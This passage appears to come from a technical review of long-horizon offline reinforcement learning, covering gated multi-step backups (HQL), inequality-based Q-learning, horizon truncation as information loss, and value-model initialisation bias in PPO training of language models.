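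On the cube task, multi-step values brought no improvement, while hierarchical cloning, which uses no bootstrapping, went from 0% to 26%. Accumulating value errors therefore cannot be the only obstacle. Park and colleagues suggest that the best action for a distant goal is a very complicated function of the state and the goal, and that subgoals break it into simpler ones. If so, the difficulty lies in representing or learning the policy.

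No method mastered all four tasks. Even with a billion transitions, every method failed completely on one of the five goals in the larger puzzle. SHARSA's success with the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million to a billion transitions. SHARSA's two levels shorten the horizon only by a fixed factor, so errors could build up again on a longer task.

### The price of longer backups

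An n-step target includes the rewards that followed the recorded actions. If some of those actions were poor, the target is too low, even if the first action was excellent. Let Ā be the average amount by which a recorded action is worse than the one the learned policy would take. For random residuals, Xu and colleagues derive an approximate law for the error at the start of a task:

error² ≈ (H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · Ā²

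Longer backups reduce the first term, the accumulated residuals, but increase the second, the bias from poor actions. For H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, one-step learning has an error of about 3.2. If each recorded action lowers the return by 0.001 on average, 64-step backups reduce the error to 1.1. If the average loss is 0.01, they raise it to 9.9. Neither more data of the same kind nor a perfect function class would remove the bias from poor actions.

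In the lock task, 64-step learning failed when Xu and colleagues replaced 0.2% of the later actions with wrong ones, even though 88% of the 64-step stretches contained no mistakes. This test is especially harsh because one wrong action sends the agent back to the first state.

Their method, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), decides at each recorded action whether to continue the backup. It first trains a model to imitate the behaviour in the data and samples N actions from it. If the current value estimates rank the recorded action at least as high as the best sample, a gate c is set to 1, and otherwise to 0. The target is

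target_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) + γ · c_{t+1} · ( target_{t+1} − Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) )

where V is the estimated value of the policy's own choice. With c = 0, this is an ordinary one-step target. With c = 1, it also passes back what the later target adds to the current estimate.

The gate c is a limiting case of importance sampling. When values are stored in a table, the correct values remain a fixed point if c never exceeds the learned policy's probability of the action divided by the data policy's. Policies that generate actions from noise often don't provide these probabilities. But if the learned policy puts nearly all its weight on the best action the data policy might take, the largest permissible gate becomes a comparison of values.

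After online practice on 30 robot tasks, HQL had an average success rate of 0.74, up from 0.40 at the end of offline training. The best plain baseline, 8-step learning, averaged 0.49 after online practice. Removing only the gate from HQL gave the worst average of all. In a separate test on eight long manipulation tasks from OCBench, a version of HQL that chooses 25 actions at a time scored 0.82, while plain 100-step and 200-step learning scored 0.53 and 0.46. Each method had only one run per task in this test.

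The error law explains little of this gain. With N = 4, 77% of HQL's targets covered a single step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. If the recorded actions were no better or worse than the samples, one in five would pass the gate, and these shares would be 80% and 16%. The average target covers about 1.3 steps, which by the law should reduce the accumulated error by only about 12%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the choice of which targets to extend. The gate also depends on the network's ranking of actions, so errors in the values can cause errors in the gate.

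### Inequalities instead of longer targets

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, keep the one-step target and use longer stretches of data only as a check. Following recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally cannot be better, on average, than acting optimally from the second action on. For any recorded stretch from step i to a later step j, the optimal values therefore satisfy

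Q*(s_i, a_i) ≥ expected [ discounted rewards from i to j + γ^(j−i) · V*(s_j) ]

One penalty raises the estimate on the left of the inequality when it is lower than the sampled right-hand side. A second penalty lowers a later estimate when it implies a better result than acting optimally from an earlier state. Neither applies when the inequality holds, so a run of poor actions does not lower the estimated value of a good first action the way it would with an n-step target.

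In tests on the giant humanoid maze, which takes thousands of steps, one-step learning never succeeded. Four-step targets succeeded 38.4% of the time, and 64-step targets only 6.1%. The new method, with stretches of 64 steps, reached 75.7%.

Every reward in this maze is −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive. But in 14 of 15 one-step runs, the average estimate rose above zero and kept growing, to more than 900. This was more than a slow build-up of small errors. It resembles Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, where each round of backup and regression multiplied the error. With the penalties, the estimates stayed within the range of possible values. The experiment does not show whether the network's function class or its training caused the divergence.

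The penalties introduce a bias if outcomes are random, because they treat one sampled outcome as an average. For example, if an action leads, two steps later, to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, its true value is ½. The penalties push the estimate up after a lucky outcome but don't push it down after an unlucky one, so with the default weights it settles at ⅔. In tests with random noise added to the robots' actions, the method still did at least as well as one-step learning.

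Xu and colleagues also ran this method on their 30 tasks, where it averaged 62%, compared with 74% for HQL. But HQL reached only 28% on the giant humanoid maze, where Abraham and colleagues had reported 75.7% for their method. Results on the same maze evidently depend heavily on the rest of the set-up.

### What a cut-off horizon can hide

A learner can also shorten the horizon by ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can keep the learner from identifying the optimal policy, even with unlimited data and a perfect function class.

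In one of their examples, the agent chooses at each of 11 steps between a greedy action with reward 1 and a patient action with reward 0, and it receives a penalty of 100 at the end if it was ever greedy. A learner that counts only the rewards from those 11 steps chooses the greedy action every time, which gives a total of 11 before the penalty and −89 after it, whereas always choosing the patient action gives 0. In another example, the first action decides the final reward, but the learner's data include only stretches that begin after that action and end before the reward. These stretches are the same whichever action the agent took, so no learner can determine from them which action was right.

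These proofs apply to methods that leave out the value estimate at the end of the target, or whose inputs omit what the agent did earlier. Such methods lose information, and this loss is separate from misspecification, optimisation error and sampling error, so reducing those would not help. The proofs do not apply directly to the n-step methods above, because an n-step target ends with a value estimate. That estimate can carry a later penalty back to earlier decisions, provided that the state records whether the agent has been greedy.

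### Value models in language-model training

Developers also use value estimates to train language models to reason. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method, a value model predicts the final reward from the text so far. PPO makes a token more likely if the result was better than the value model predicted. A reasoning text can be thousands of tokens long, with a single reward at the end.

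In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) investigated why PPO training could shorten a model's reasoning until its performance collapsed. They traced the problem to the common practice of initialising the value model from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a lower score the less complete it is. The value model's initial predictions are therefore too low for early tokens. If the true chance of success is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.2, the final result is on average 0.3 better than predicted, whatever the token was. PPO then favours early tokens over late ones, and the model learns to write shorter answers.

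The proposed remedy is to train the value model before PPO begins, on answers from a fixed language model, with the actual final reward as the target for every token. More training of the same network can correct the bias, so the cause is poor initialisation rather than a misspecified function class.

Bootstrapping also weakens the signal from distant rewards. PPO often uses a parameter λ to mix actual rewards with value estimates. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens ahead has a weight of only 0.6% in a token's target, and the value model's own later predictions make up nearly all the rest. *VAPO* (2025), a follow-up, recommends training the value model with λ = 1, which removes the bootstrapping and gives the final reward full weight in every token's target. This follows Yuan and colleagues, who had used λ = 1 for the value model and 0.95 for updating the language model.
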